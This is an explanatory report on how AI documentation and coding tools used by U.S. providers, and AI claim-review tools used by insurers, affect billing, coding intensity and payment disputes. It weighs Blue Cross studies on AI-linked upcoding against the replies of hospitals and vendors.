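# AI-Assisted Billing and AI-Assisted Denial in U.S. Health Care: What Happens When Both Sides of a Payment Dispute Automate

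## How a medical bill is coded, reviewed and disputed in the United States

Hospitals, clinics and doctors in the United States earn most of their income by sending coded requests for payment to insurers. The insurer, or payer, may be a private company or a public programme such as Medicare, the federal scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The payer decides whether to pay and how much, and the two sides often disagree.

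Providers (the hospitals, clinics and clinicians that deliver care and bill for it) now use artificial intelligence (AI) to document care, translate that documentation into billing codes and contest refusals to pay. Insurers use AI to review claims and to reduce or refuse payment. It is unclear whether automating both sides makes disputes cheaper to settle or more numerous.

### From request to appeal

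Some care requires the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorization. The provider describes the patient and the proposed treatment, and the insurer checks whether the plan covers it and whether the patient medically needs it. The treatments that require authorization vary by insurer. Four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes require it at all four, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) report on its workshop with hospital, insurer, technology and government leaders. Providers still submit most requests at least partly by phone, fax or manual entry. If the insurer's reviewer doubts that the treatment is medically necessary, the treating doctor may have to argue for it with a doctor representing the insurer, in a conversation known as peer-to-peer review.

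After the patient receives care, the clinician writes a note that both the next clinician and the billing department will read. A coder, the clinician or software translates the note into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services delivered. If the clinician deals with a problem but leaves it out of the note, the provider has no record to defend a code for it.

A claim is the coded request for payment. The insurer checks that the patient belongs to the plan, that the plan covers the service and that the codes fit together, and it selects some claims for closer review. It can then pay in full, pay at a lower code than the one billed (downcoding) or refuse to pay. A denial is any refusal to authorize care or to pay for it, in whole or in part. Checking whether care is medically necessary is called utilization review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims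 Review* (2026), an issue brief from a health policy research organization, notes that insurers do this before, during and after care.

A patient or provider who objects to an insurer's decision appeals first to the insurer. If that fails, according to KFF, everyone with private coverage can seek external review by a body independent of the plan, while Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, run their own appeal systems. External review mainly protects patients, and it is better suited to a dispute over a refused operation than one over the price of a visit. A doctor in an insurer's network who thinks a payment is too low usually has to follow the dispute procedure in the network contract.

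PHTI and KFF describe AI tools at most of these steps. Where the table has a dash, they describe none.

| Step | Provider's tool | Insurer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Drafts the case for medical necessity and fills in the form | Sorts requests by complexity and supports the reviewer's decision |
| Visit and clinical note | Ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the note | – |
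| Coding and claim | Suggests codes, checks eligibility, prepares the claim | – |
| Review of the claim | – | Predicts coverage from past claims; flags or lowers high visit levels |
| Appeal | Drafts the appeal letter (patients can use similar tools) | – |

### How codes become money

Codes turn into payment by three routes, and each rewards a fuller record in a different way.

For an office visit, the doctor picks an evaluation-and-management (E/M) code, which sets the visit's level by its complexity or by the time it took. Higher levels pay more. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes comes in for a routine follow-up, and the doctor renews a prescription. If the note shows that the doctor managed both conditions, it supports level 4. If it mentions the diabetes only as background, level 3 is the safer choice. The doctor bills level 4, for $130, but the insurer thinks the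 visit was a level 3, worth $90. The $40 difference depends as much on a sentence or two in the note as on what happened during the visit.

The dollar figures are round and illustrative but plausible. *Prescription Drug Prior Authorization* (Carroll et al., 2026) reports that Medicare pays $64 to $90 around Richmond, Virginia, for the common level 3 code.

Hospital stays work differently. Medicare pays a fixed sum per stay, set by the diagnosis-related group, or DRG, to which the stay belongs. The calculation appears in MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a primer from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It starts from a national base rate, $6,753 for operating costs in fiscal year 2026, adjusts that for local wages, and multiplies the result by a weight that reflects how costly patients in the group usually are:

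payment ≈ adjusted base rate × DRG weight

Some hospitals then receive additions, for instance for training doctors or treating many poor patients.

The main reason for the stay and any procedures determine which of 346 base groups the stay belongs to. Most of these groups are split into two or three according to whether the patient also had a complication or an accompanying illness, and how serious it was, which makes 772 groups in all. Hospitals can list up to 24 of these secondary diagnoses. If one of them, such as severe malnutrition, raises a stay's weight from 1.0 to 1.4 (again illustrative numbers), the operating payment rises from $6,753 to about $9,454. The additional $2,700 or so gives the hospital a reason to look for such a diagnosis and the insurer a reason to question it.

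The remaining route pays insurers through Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover Medicare enrollees for a monthly sum per member. Medicare adjusts that sum with a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses and on characteristics such as age and sex. According to the American Action Forum's *Primer* on the subject, a score of 1.0 represents a person whose expected costs equal the average in traditional Medicare. With an illustrative base payment of $1,000 a month, a diagnosis that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2 brings the plan another $2,400 a year. Medicare has good reason to make the adjustment, since a flat payment would push plans to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones.

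Medicare Advantage plans also earn more when they record more diagnoses. Coding intensity is how sick patients appear from their codes, whether or not they are sicker. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) lists thorough documentation and fraudulent data among the reasons coding intensity is higher in Medicare Advantage, and acknowledges that no one can fully separate these causes with the available data. The commission projects that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only part of that difference, because plans also enroll people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

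A fuller record is therefore not the same as upcoding, which is billing a higher-paying code than the patient's condition or the care supports. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians commonly write down too little, leaving out longstanding conditions or understating how hard a decision was. In the example, the doctor may have done level 4 work and written a level 3 note. In the payment system, that case is hard to distinguish from a level 3 visit with a level 4 note.

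### Who pays whom

Traditional Medicare pays providers directly. Hospitals receive a payment per discharge and doctors receive a separate one under a fee schedule, according to the *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* page from CMS, the agency that runs the programme. Traditional Medicare has historically not used prior authorization to limit the use of services, but KFF reports that the government is now trying it for selected services in six states, with AI companies running the reviews.

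Medicare Advantage, which according to Healthcare Dive now covers more than half of Medicare enrollees, involves two payments. Medicare pays the plan according to the member's risk score, and the plan pays the doctor or hospital, often by visit level and DRG as traditional Medicare does. The plan therefore gains when diagnoses raise a member's risk score but loses when they raise the price of a visit or stay. The provider gains from the higher price, but Dai and colleagues note that it shares in the higher risk payments only if its contract with the plan provides for it.

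Most people under 65 have insurance through an employer, and some buy their own on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Marketplace insurers collect premiums, often with a federal subsidy, and bear the cost of claims. Employer coverage can work the same way, but according to KFF most workers with such coverage are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims with its own money and an insurance company typically just administers them. An insurance company that reduces the payment for the $130 visit to $90 may therefore be saving the employer $40. Self-funded plans are also exempt from most state insurance law, so state rules on AI in claims review do not apply to many workers' coverage.

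The visit level also affects what the patient pays. Someone who owes 20% of the bill pays $26 for the level 4 visit and $18 for the level 3 visit.

### What the argument costs

This system was expensive to run before insurers and providers adopted AI. *Active steps to reduce administrative spending associated with financial transactions* (Sahni, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimates that private insurers and providers together spend $12 to $19 on the average claim, across more than nine billion claims a year, and that a claim takes four to six weeks to process and pay. A simple claim costs $7 to $10 and a complex one $35 to $40. If the dispute over the office visit makes it a typical complex claim, the two sides will together spend about as much on handling the claim as the amount in dispute.

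Prior authorization costs more per item. The same paper estimates that one submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Each round therefore costs $60 to $80 in total, and a request returned for missing paperwork can incur that cost again. These figures are widely repeated. PHTI takes them from *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), which takes them from the 2023 paper, so the repetition adds no confirmation. Nikhil Sahni, who led both papers, works at McKinsey, a consulting firm with clients in the industry.

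Carroll and colleagues, who had no outside funding and declared no conflicts, reviewed studies that timed staff working on authorizations for prescription drugs. The sounder studies estimated that an authorization took 25 to 64 minutes and cost a physician practice $21 to $49 in labour, excluding rent, equipment and other overheads. The figure of $20 to $30 for the provider's cost is therefore plausible, and perhaps low for drugs.

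The usual estimate of waste from administrative complexity in U.S. health care is $266 billion a year, a figure that deserves some caution. It comes from *Waste in the US Health Care System* (Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh, 2019), a literature review whose authors worked for the insurer Humana and for UPMC Health Plan. The review found only two usable estimates for this category and added them: $248 billion for billing and coding, and $17.6 billion for the time doctors spend reporting on quality.

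The $248 billion in turn comes from *Excess Administrative Costs Burden the U.S. Health Care System*, a 2019 brief from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The brief applies shares from a 2010 National Academy of Medicine report to projected 2019 spending, which gives $496 billion in billing and insurance costs, and counts about half of that as excess. People who quote the figure in 2026 as the yearly waste are therefore using a 2019 projection based on older proportions.

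Other estimates also suggest that the total is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but any more exact figure is doubtful. Fiedler (2023) told the Senate Budget Committee that providers alone would spend $396 billion on billing and insurance work that year, using the same National Academy shares (13% of revenue for physician practices, 8.5% for hospitals). A Health Affairs brief covered by Healthcare Dive put ineffective administrative spending of all kinds at $285 billion to $570 billion in 2019.

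Some of the spending is useful. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that notes written partly for billing can also help the next doctor. But much of the expense comes from the variety of contracts. *Developing a Computable Payer Provider Contract* (2026) describes insurers and providers both keeping specialized software and finance staff to follow custom contracts whose terms, like the coverage policies around them, change frequently.

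Work of this kind looks well suited to automation, which would save a great deal if the number of disputes stayed the same, but that number may rise. Suppose the doctor has an even chance of winning back the $40. An appeal is then worth $20 on average, so if it takes $25 of staff time, the doctor lets the matter drop. If software can produce the appeal for $2, it makes sense to appeal every time. The insurer faces similar arithmetic when it decides how many level 4 visits to question. Automation can therefore lower the cost of each dispute while increasing the number of disputes, so the total cost could rise or fall.

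Participants in PHTI's workshop said automated exchanges were already happening in prior authorization, and some called them "bot wars". The participants spoke anonymously, many had money at stake, and PHTI did not measure how common these exchanges were. PHTI found no evidence so far that faster handling had lowered the average cost per claim once the cost of the AI was included.

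## How AI documentation and coding tools change what is billed

Before an insurer sees a claim, software may have helped write the clinical note, identify the diagnoses and choose the billing codes. Any of these steps can change the payment.

### From conversation to claim

An ambient scribe begins with a recording. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) describe how one scribe, Abridge, works at a network of six hospitals. They thank Abridge for administrative support, and their accuracy figures come from the company's own tests.

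The doctor records the visit on a phone or computer, and speech recognition turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. In Abridge's tests, the transcript had about 13 errors per 100 words but captured 97% of medical terms. Errors in ordinary words still matter, because a missing "no" can do as much damage as a misheard drug name.

A language model then rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, with the usual sections for the history of the complaint, the physical examination, and the doctor's assessment and plan. It also draws on notes from earlier visits and diagnoses already in the patient's record. This helps because patients rarely recite their whole history, but an old diagnosis could also enter the new note without anyone mentioning it during the visit.

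Another model checks the draft against the transcript. When it finds a statement that the conversation does not support, it grades how weak the support is and how much harm the error could do. The system then corrects the statement, removes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. Abridge reports that the model catches 97% of invented statements on an internal benchmark.

Some mistakes do have support in the transcript. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed clinicians' comments on Reddit, including one from someone who had just seen a married couple. The wife had been in hospital with an orthopaedic problem, and the husband had recently had gastrointestinal bleeding. Abridge's draft attributed both to the wife. The couple probably talked about the bleeding, in which case a check against the transcript could easily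 have missed the error. One anonymous comment doesn't show how often this happens, but a diagnosis could plausibly reach the wrong chart this way.

The doctor can highlight any passage to see the words it came from, then edits and signs the note. Doctors at the network who used the drafts left most of the text unchanged. Recordings and transcripts there are kept for only 30 days. If the insurer questions the visit after that, both sides have to argue from the note.

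Coding is the next step. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), written for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, describes software that reads the note alongside laboratory results and the list of the patient's known conditions, then proposes further diagnoses or a combination of codes that pays more. A coder can accept or reject the proposals, but some vendors, such as CodaMetrix, sell "autonomous" coding, in which the software assigns the codes itself. The claim then goes to the insurer.

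Researchers often test coding models by how well they reproduce human coding. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* (Nasser, 2025) reviews several of these tests. One model identified level 4 and 5 emergency visits with an area under the curve of 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Another was 87% accurate on spinal operations compared with a senior coder. These scores are weak evidence that the codes are right, since a model that copied coders' mistakes would also score well.

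### Two routes to a higher payment

In the clinic, a scribe can raise the follow-up visit for blood pressure and diabetes from level 3 to level 4. Suppose the doctor asks about the patient's blood sugar and decides to continue the diabetes medicine, but is running late and types a note that covers only the blood pressure. A scribe would have recorded the exchange and put the diabetes, with the decision to continue the medicine, under assessment and plan. The note would then support level 4 for work the doctor did. But if the diabetes had come up only in passing and the scribe had written that remark up as a plan, the note would look much the same.

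In hospital billing, the extra money comes from secondary diagnoses, some of which can rest on a single laboratory value that software can look for in every chart. One example is acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after sudden blood loss. The main evidence for it is a low hemoglobin reading. *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, an entry in the software vendor RapidClaims' code book, lists it as a complication or comorbidity, the class of secondary diagnosis that can move a stay into a higher-paying DRG.

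Suppose a woman has a caesarean, and a routine blood test the next day shows low haemoglobin. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.1 Definitions Manual* sorts caesareans without sterilization by their secondary diagnoses alone. A stay with a major complication goes into DRG 786, one with an ordinary complication into DRG 787, and one with neither into DRG 788. If she has no other complication, the anaemia code determines whether her stay goes into DRG 787 or 788.

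IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary, puts Medicare's base rates for fiscal year 2026 at $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital costs such as buildings, or $7,276.76 together. Multiplying that by the weights in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, which lists Medicare's figures for the same year, gives the payment before local adjustments:

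| | Anaemia not coded | Anaemia coded |
|---|---|---|
| DRG | 788 | 787 |
| Weight | 0.9588 | 1.1168 |
| Payment | $6,977 | $8,127 |

The code adds $1,150, or 16%. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, and the new base rates are about 1.5% higher, so the difference should be similar now unless the weights for these two groups have changed much.

Medicare covers few births, and private insurers negotiate their own prices, so the dollar amounts are only a rough guide to what a hospital would receive for a caesarean. Surgery for a broken hip is more common among Medicare patients. For hip or femur operations other than joint replacements, the same anaemia code can raise the weight from 1.6310 to 2.0945, which adds about $3,370 to the payment.

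The first complication of a given grade brings the whole increase in payment. If the woman's record already lists another complication of the same grade, adding the anaemia doesn't raise the payment, though it can preserve the increase if the insurer rejects the other complication. Searching charts therefore pays most where the coder has found no complication.

### What a new code can mean

Now suppose three women have caesareans at a hospital that has just bought coding software, and all three claims include the anaemia code.

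AI documentation software corrected an underpayment in the case of a woman who bled heavily and needed a transfusion. In earlier years, her doctor would have treated the anemia but forgotten to record it, and the hospital would have been paid $1,150 less.

Another woman's haemoglobin was slightly low. She felt well, received no treatment for it, and went home on the usual day. The diagnosis is real, but the higher payment weight reflects the average cost of patients with complications, and she cost no more than a patient without one. Billing for it is upcoding if the code should reflect the care she received, but not if it should reflect her condition.

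The remaining woman never had anaemia. Intravenous fluids had diluted her blood before the test, and the software proposed a diagnosis that nobody checked. The code is false and the extra payment is an error, even if no one at the hospital meant to cheat.

These claims have the same code and earn the same payment. The number of anaemia codes rises in each case, so a rise alone cannot show whether billing has become more or less accurate.

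As a partial check on coding, Wennberg and colleagues compare coded anaemias with blood transfusions, which appear reliably in claims. If the codes rise and the transfusions do not, the researchers infer that coding has changed and bleeding has not. That is reasonable, but the comparison cannot distinguish a mild anaemia from one that never existed, and a woman who received iron instead of blood would look untreated. Telling these cases apart requires reading the chart and agreeing on a threshold for anaemia, but hospitals and insurers have financial reasons to prefer different thresholds.

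### When the insurer wants more codes

So far the hospital gains from an extra diagnosis and the insurer pays for it. A Medicare Advantage plan can also gain if the diagnosis raises the member's risk score.

Not every diagnosis raises the risk score. Medicare builds the score from groups of conditions called hierarchical condition categories, and HCC Buddy's *Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a page on a coding reference site, places this anaemia in none of them. If a Medicare Advantage member has hip surgery and the plan pays by DRG at Medicare's rates, the anaemia code can cost the plan about $3,370 without increasing what Medicare pays the plan, which gives the plan a financial reason to contest the code.

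Diabetes does count towards the risk score. When the doctor's note shows that she managed the patient's diabetes, the plan may have to pay $40 more for the visit. But Medicare also pays the plan for the diagnosis in that note, if no other visit that year has already documented it. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a diagnosis that adds 0.2 to the risk score brings the plan $2,400 a year. The plan could refuse to pay the extra $40 and still count the diagnosis towards the risk score.

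Insurers add to the diagnoses doctors send them through home health assessments and reviews of members' charts. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that these practices raise risk scores and payments. Medicare offsets part of the increase with a coding adjustment, which Dai and colleagues expect to grow if AI speeds up the capture of diagnoses.

When a provider's contract gives it a share of the plan's risk payments, the provider and the plan both want a longer list of diagnoses. Neither has much reason to question a doubtful one, and Medicare bears the cost. This incentive existed before ambient scribes. Hospitals have long used prompts in their record systems to remind clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment.

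The same company may therefore dispute a hospital's secondary diagnoses while its own staff search charts for more. The company may still be right about a particular anaemia diagnosis, but this suggests that insurers object to codes they have to pay for rather than to coding intensity as such. Dai and colleagues reason from the payment rules here and do not measure how often an insurer does both.

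### How vendors sell the tools

Vendors first sold ambient scribes as a way to reduce burnout and evening paperwork. They now also emphasize revenue. Dai and colleagues point to a July 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare, a scribe company, promoted its product's "revenue-cycle performance". They suggest two reasons for the change. Doximity, a network for doctors, gives its members a free scribe, so rivals need to offer more than transcription. And because insurers do not pay separately for scribe use, higher billing helps providers cover the subscription.

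Wennberg and colleagues collected some of the vendors' marketing claims:

- Ambience advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.
- SmarterDx, whose software searches hospital charts before the bill goes out, advertises a return of five to one from the first day. Its case studies credit the software with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care.
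- Arintra, a coding company, reports a 5.1% rise in revenue at Mercyhealth.

Companies choose their best customers for case studies, and Blue Cross had its own reason to pick striking examples. Even if every figure is correct, none shows how much of the money came from conditions that doctors had treated but not recorded. The vendors' claims are better evidence of what hospitals think they are buying, because a vendor that advertises millions in new revenue expects hospital finance departments to want it.

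### How many hospitals use them

Ambient scribes have spread quickly. By June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals that use Epic, a common electronic record system, had adopted one, according to a study covered in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic hospitals made up 42.4% of the more than 6,500 hospitals in the sample, so at least a quarter of all U.S. hospitals had a scribe by then. Doctors also started using the tools quickly at the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, where more than half had produced a note with Abridge within a month of getting access, and nearly all had within fourteen months.

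The newest surveys cover AI use more generally. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of the 120 health systems polled by a market research firm used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of the 1,692 doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. A doctor who uses a chatbot to look up a drug would count, so these figures overstate the use of AI for notes and billing.

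Use is also still uneven within organizations. In a Deloitte survey cited in the same HIT Consultant article (2026), about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and only 2% ran it throughout the organization.

Coding software is the tool most likely to change a hospital's DRGs, but figures on its use are older and more limited. The best available come from an autumn 2024 survey of 43 health systems. All of them reported some activity towards adopting ambient notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Wennberg and colleagues report from the same survey that 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient scribes, and 45% were testing or had fully deployed autonomous coding. Because the 45% includes trials, the share sending out bills coded by software may have been far lower, though it has probably grown in the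 two years since.

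## Whether AI has raised billing, and whether the added codes are accurate

Hospitals code more of their stays as complicated than they did three years ago, and doctors bill for more high-level visits. Both trends began before AI tools were common, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added. Checking whether the added codes are accurate is even harder, because it requires reading the charts, which researchers have rarely done.

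### Coding rose before AI could write a note

Federal inspectors found that hospitals increasingly billed Medicare for higher-severity stays between 2014 and 2019, and considered many of the stays vulnerable to inappropriate payment. Wennberg and colleagues cite this finding along with a *JAMA Network Open* study of the years 2012 to 2016, which found that hospitals coded more stays with major complications and earned more for them, although their patients had not become correspondingly sicker. Human coders searched the charts in those years.

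In doctors' offices, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 also rose, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health. Emergency departments and urgent care centres had increases of about the same size. Trilliant also cites a multistate analysis which estimated that hospitals received $14.6 billion more in 2019 than they would have under earlier coding practices.

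Insurers have a similar history in Medicare Advantage. In 2025, MedPAC attributed $40 billion in Medicare Advantage overpayments to coding, according to the American Hospital Association's (AHA) *Fact Sheet* (2026). The AHA calls the full amount upcoding, a stronger claim than MedPAC makes. MedPAC's $76 billion figure for 2026 is not comparable because it covers more than coding. The $40 billion is many times larger than any estimate so far of what AI has added to hospital bills.

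Coding was already increasing by 2022, so a study that begins in 2022 or 2023 needs to find more than an increase to attribute it to AI. It has to show that the increase accelerated, or that it was larger at hospitals that used AI tools.

### The insurers' first study

Wennberg and colleagues tried to show the first of these. They work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, and used claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 from plans with about 62 million members. They kept only DRGs with more than one severity level and counted a stay as complex if its DRG included a complication or accompanying illness. They then separated the 10% of hospitals where the complex share had grown most from the rest.

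They also looked at anaemia after childbirth, the diagnosis in the earlier caesarean example. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays coded for anaemia had grown by at least 30% with hospitals where it had grown less or fallen.

| Share of stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
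| Anaemia coded, high-growth maternity hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion given, high-growth maternity hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia coded, other maternity hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion given, other maternity hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The maternity figures are more informative. At the high-growth hospitals, the share of women discharged with an anaemia code rose by about eight percentage points, while the share who received a transfusion rose by less than 0.5 percentage points. That was still a rise of half in the transfusion rate, so Wennberg and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as flat, but the extra transfusions could account for only about one in twenty of the extra codes.

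Some of the other codes may have corrected earlier undercoding. The high-growth hospitals started out coding anaemia half as often as the rest. If the rate elsewhere was about right, which nobody checked, the first half of their increase brought them up to normal and the second half took them well past it.

The comparison with transfusions is good evidence that most of the added cases were not severe, but weaker evidence that they were false, because some women may have received iron instead of a transfusion.

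One Blue Cross plan reviewed charts from a hospital system it chose from among the largest national outliers. The system used the anaemia code in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. Working with the plan's own obstetrician, the auditors found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

If the audited cases were typical, no more than about 4.7% of the system's maternity stays had a valid anaemia code in 2024. That is more than the 2.9% coded in 2022, so the system could have been missing some real cases before and inventing many more afterwards. The finding is damaging for the system, but it comes from an insurer that pays the system's bills. Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many charts were audited or which criteria were used, and the system might well dispute those criteria. The audit also covered only the most extreme system, so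 it doesn't show how many codes are wrong at an ordinary hospital.

### Was it AI?

Ranking hospitals by growth always produces a fast-growing group, even if the differences are due only to chance. The smallest hospitals in the study had about 40 stays a quarter, so their share of complex stays can easily swing by ten percentage points. But chance would mostly produce a low first quarter and a high last one. The share at the fastest-growing hospitals rose in ten of the eleven quarters after the first, so something probably did change there.

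These hospitals began 4.4 points below the others and ended 4.4 points above them, so part of the change was catching up. A hospital that had neglected its coding could make the same gain by hiring better coders, with or without software.

The rise only loosely matches the timing of AI adoption. Wennberg and colleagues date heavier use of AI tools to 2024 and 2025, but the complex share at the fastest-growing hospitals was already 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, so more than half of the 13-point rise came before 2024. Early adopters may have started sooner, but the study has no data on which hospitals used AI or when they began. It relies on national surveys and a list of hospital and vendor press releases announcing new tools, and it doesn't match the hospitals named in them to the fast-growing group. DHInsights, a trade publication, fairly called the link to AI "not definitive".

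Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of coding by comparing what the plans paid in 2024–2025 with what they would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since 2022–2023. By this method, coding accounts for about a fifth of the 9% rise in hospital spending per member between 2023 and 2024, or a little under two percentage points. The calculation removes the effect of higher prices but not the effect of sicker patients, so the estimate also includes any added spending due to a real increase in illness.

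The study estimates $22 million in extra maternity spending over the whole period from the anaemia code alone. *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, an article from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' federation, gives $22 million as the cost in one year. The study's time frame is presumably the correct one.

BCBSA also announced a national figure of about $2.3 billion that "may be tied to" aggressive, AI-enabled coding. Only $663 million of this was for hospital stays. The other $1.67 billion was for outpatient care, which the study did not examine, and BCBSA's announcement does not explain how it calculated either amount. HFMA (2026), an association of hospital finance managers, dropped the "may" when it covered the research, reporting that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending. The $2.3 billion estimate deserves much less weight than the anaemia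 figures.

### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026 BCBSA published a second analysis, of hospital stays through the end of 2025. BCBSA estimated that more intense coding had cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups accounted for $653 million of that, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026, Reuters). The companies cover more than 100 million people, so if the estimate includes all of them, the added cost is less than $5 per member a year.

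The underlying change was modest. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that hospitals billed 37% of stays as medically complex at the start of 2023 and 40% at the end of 2025. Those levels are well below those in the March study, which excluded DRGs without severity grades, so the two series can't be treated as one trend.

BCBSA's main clinical example was major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage in these patients rose by 55%, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. These relative increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A rise from 2% to 3.1% of patients is a 55% increase, but so is a rise from 20% to 31%. BCBSA's Razia Hashmi said that treatment had not increased to match, again citing transfusions for anaemia.

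Coding had been rising for at least a decade before 2023, so some of the three-point increase since that baseline would probably have happened without AI. If the older trend would have added two of the three points, AI and any other new cause would account for only about $300 million.

Hashmi offered a better argument than timing. In remarks quoted by Muoio (2026) in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, she asked, "Why would one hospital diverge" from a similar hospital with similar patients. She allowed that some of the new codes were probably correct but thought technology-enabled upcoding was the likelier explanation. Divergence between similar hospitals is evidence against ageing as the main cause, since an older population should affect both. It doesn't show that AI is the cause, because one hospital may have changed its coding staff or started out further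 behind in its coding. A more direct test would compare hospitals before and after they bought the software with hospitals that had not yet bought it, but BCBSA doesn't appear to have made that comparison.

Luke Chalker, a co-author of the analysis, was also more cautious in a CNBC interview than in the announcement. He said that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview in *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The analysis named no hospitals or vendors and did not show that any particular diagnosis was improper.

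AI is also a small part of the overall rise in health costs. Fortune (2026) describes a report that ranked AI first among new pressures on costs, but one of the report's authors said labour and supplies still accounted for more of the increase.

### How hospitals and vendors reply

The AHA represents the hospitals whose bills are in dispute. It called the insurers' claims unsubstantiated in its main rebuttal, published in August 2026 between the first and second Blue Cross studies. When the second study appeared, an AHA spokesperson told CNBC that the study lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

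The AHA's first explanation is that patients are sicker, because the population is ageing and chronic disease is more common. It attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to more complex patients. It also points to the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are, and which rose by about 5% over the same years.

The case-mix index is an average of DRG weights, so an added anaemia code can raise it even if the patient is no sicker. We would expect the index to rise if patients were sicker or if hospitals coded more, so a rise doesn't show which happened.

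Ageing also explains the maternity figures poorly. Mothers may be getting older, but that is unlikely to have tripled anaemia in three years at some hospitals while leaving it almost unchanged at others.

The AHA's stronger argument is that simpler care is moving out of hospitals. Suppose a hospital has 100 stays, 37 of them complex. If surgeons start treating eight of the simple cases without admitting them, 37 of the remaining 92 stays are complex, or 40%. The complex share has risen as much as it did in BCBSA's September study, without anyone adding a code. This could explain part of the $942 million, but it doesn't explain the increases for childbirth, which remains largely in hospital, or for particular diagnoses among patients having the same operation.

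Another of the AHA's explanations is that new guidelines for visit levels and changes in the diagnostic codes have led doctors to report more specific and more serious conditions. The visit guidelines matter a good deal for the studies of scribes, but they don't apply to hospital DRGs.

The AHA argues that AI tools make coding more precise within rules that have not changed. It says hospitals have audit programmes, people validate the codes, and providers have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly. Those duties exist, but they don't show how accurate the codes are, and the fact sheet gives no error rates for codes that AI proposed.

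In the rest of its rebuttal, the AHA criticizes the insurers' own conduct. It objects that some of them pay less for high-level care without reading the records, and accuses them of wanting "a sicker enrollee population" when Medicare sets their payments and a healthier one when hospitals send bills. It cites a March 2026 settlement between an insurer and the Justice Department over upcoding allegations, and a lawsuit that Massachusetts filed against another insurer in May. Trilliant adds that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage. These allegations are a fair reason to distrust the insurers as neutral judges of coding, but they have no bearing on whether the women with anaemia codes had anaemia.

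Vendors of coding software say that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider-side expert quoted by HFMA also credited better documentation. The low starting rates at the high-growth maternity hospitals give this explanation some support, but the audit is evidence against it, at least for one system.

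Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells tools that automate health care administration, opposes fully autonomous coding. She told CNBC that "we're in danger of trusting it too much" and that a wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record.

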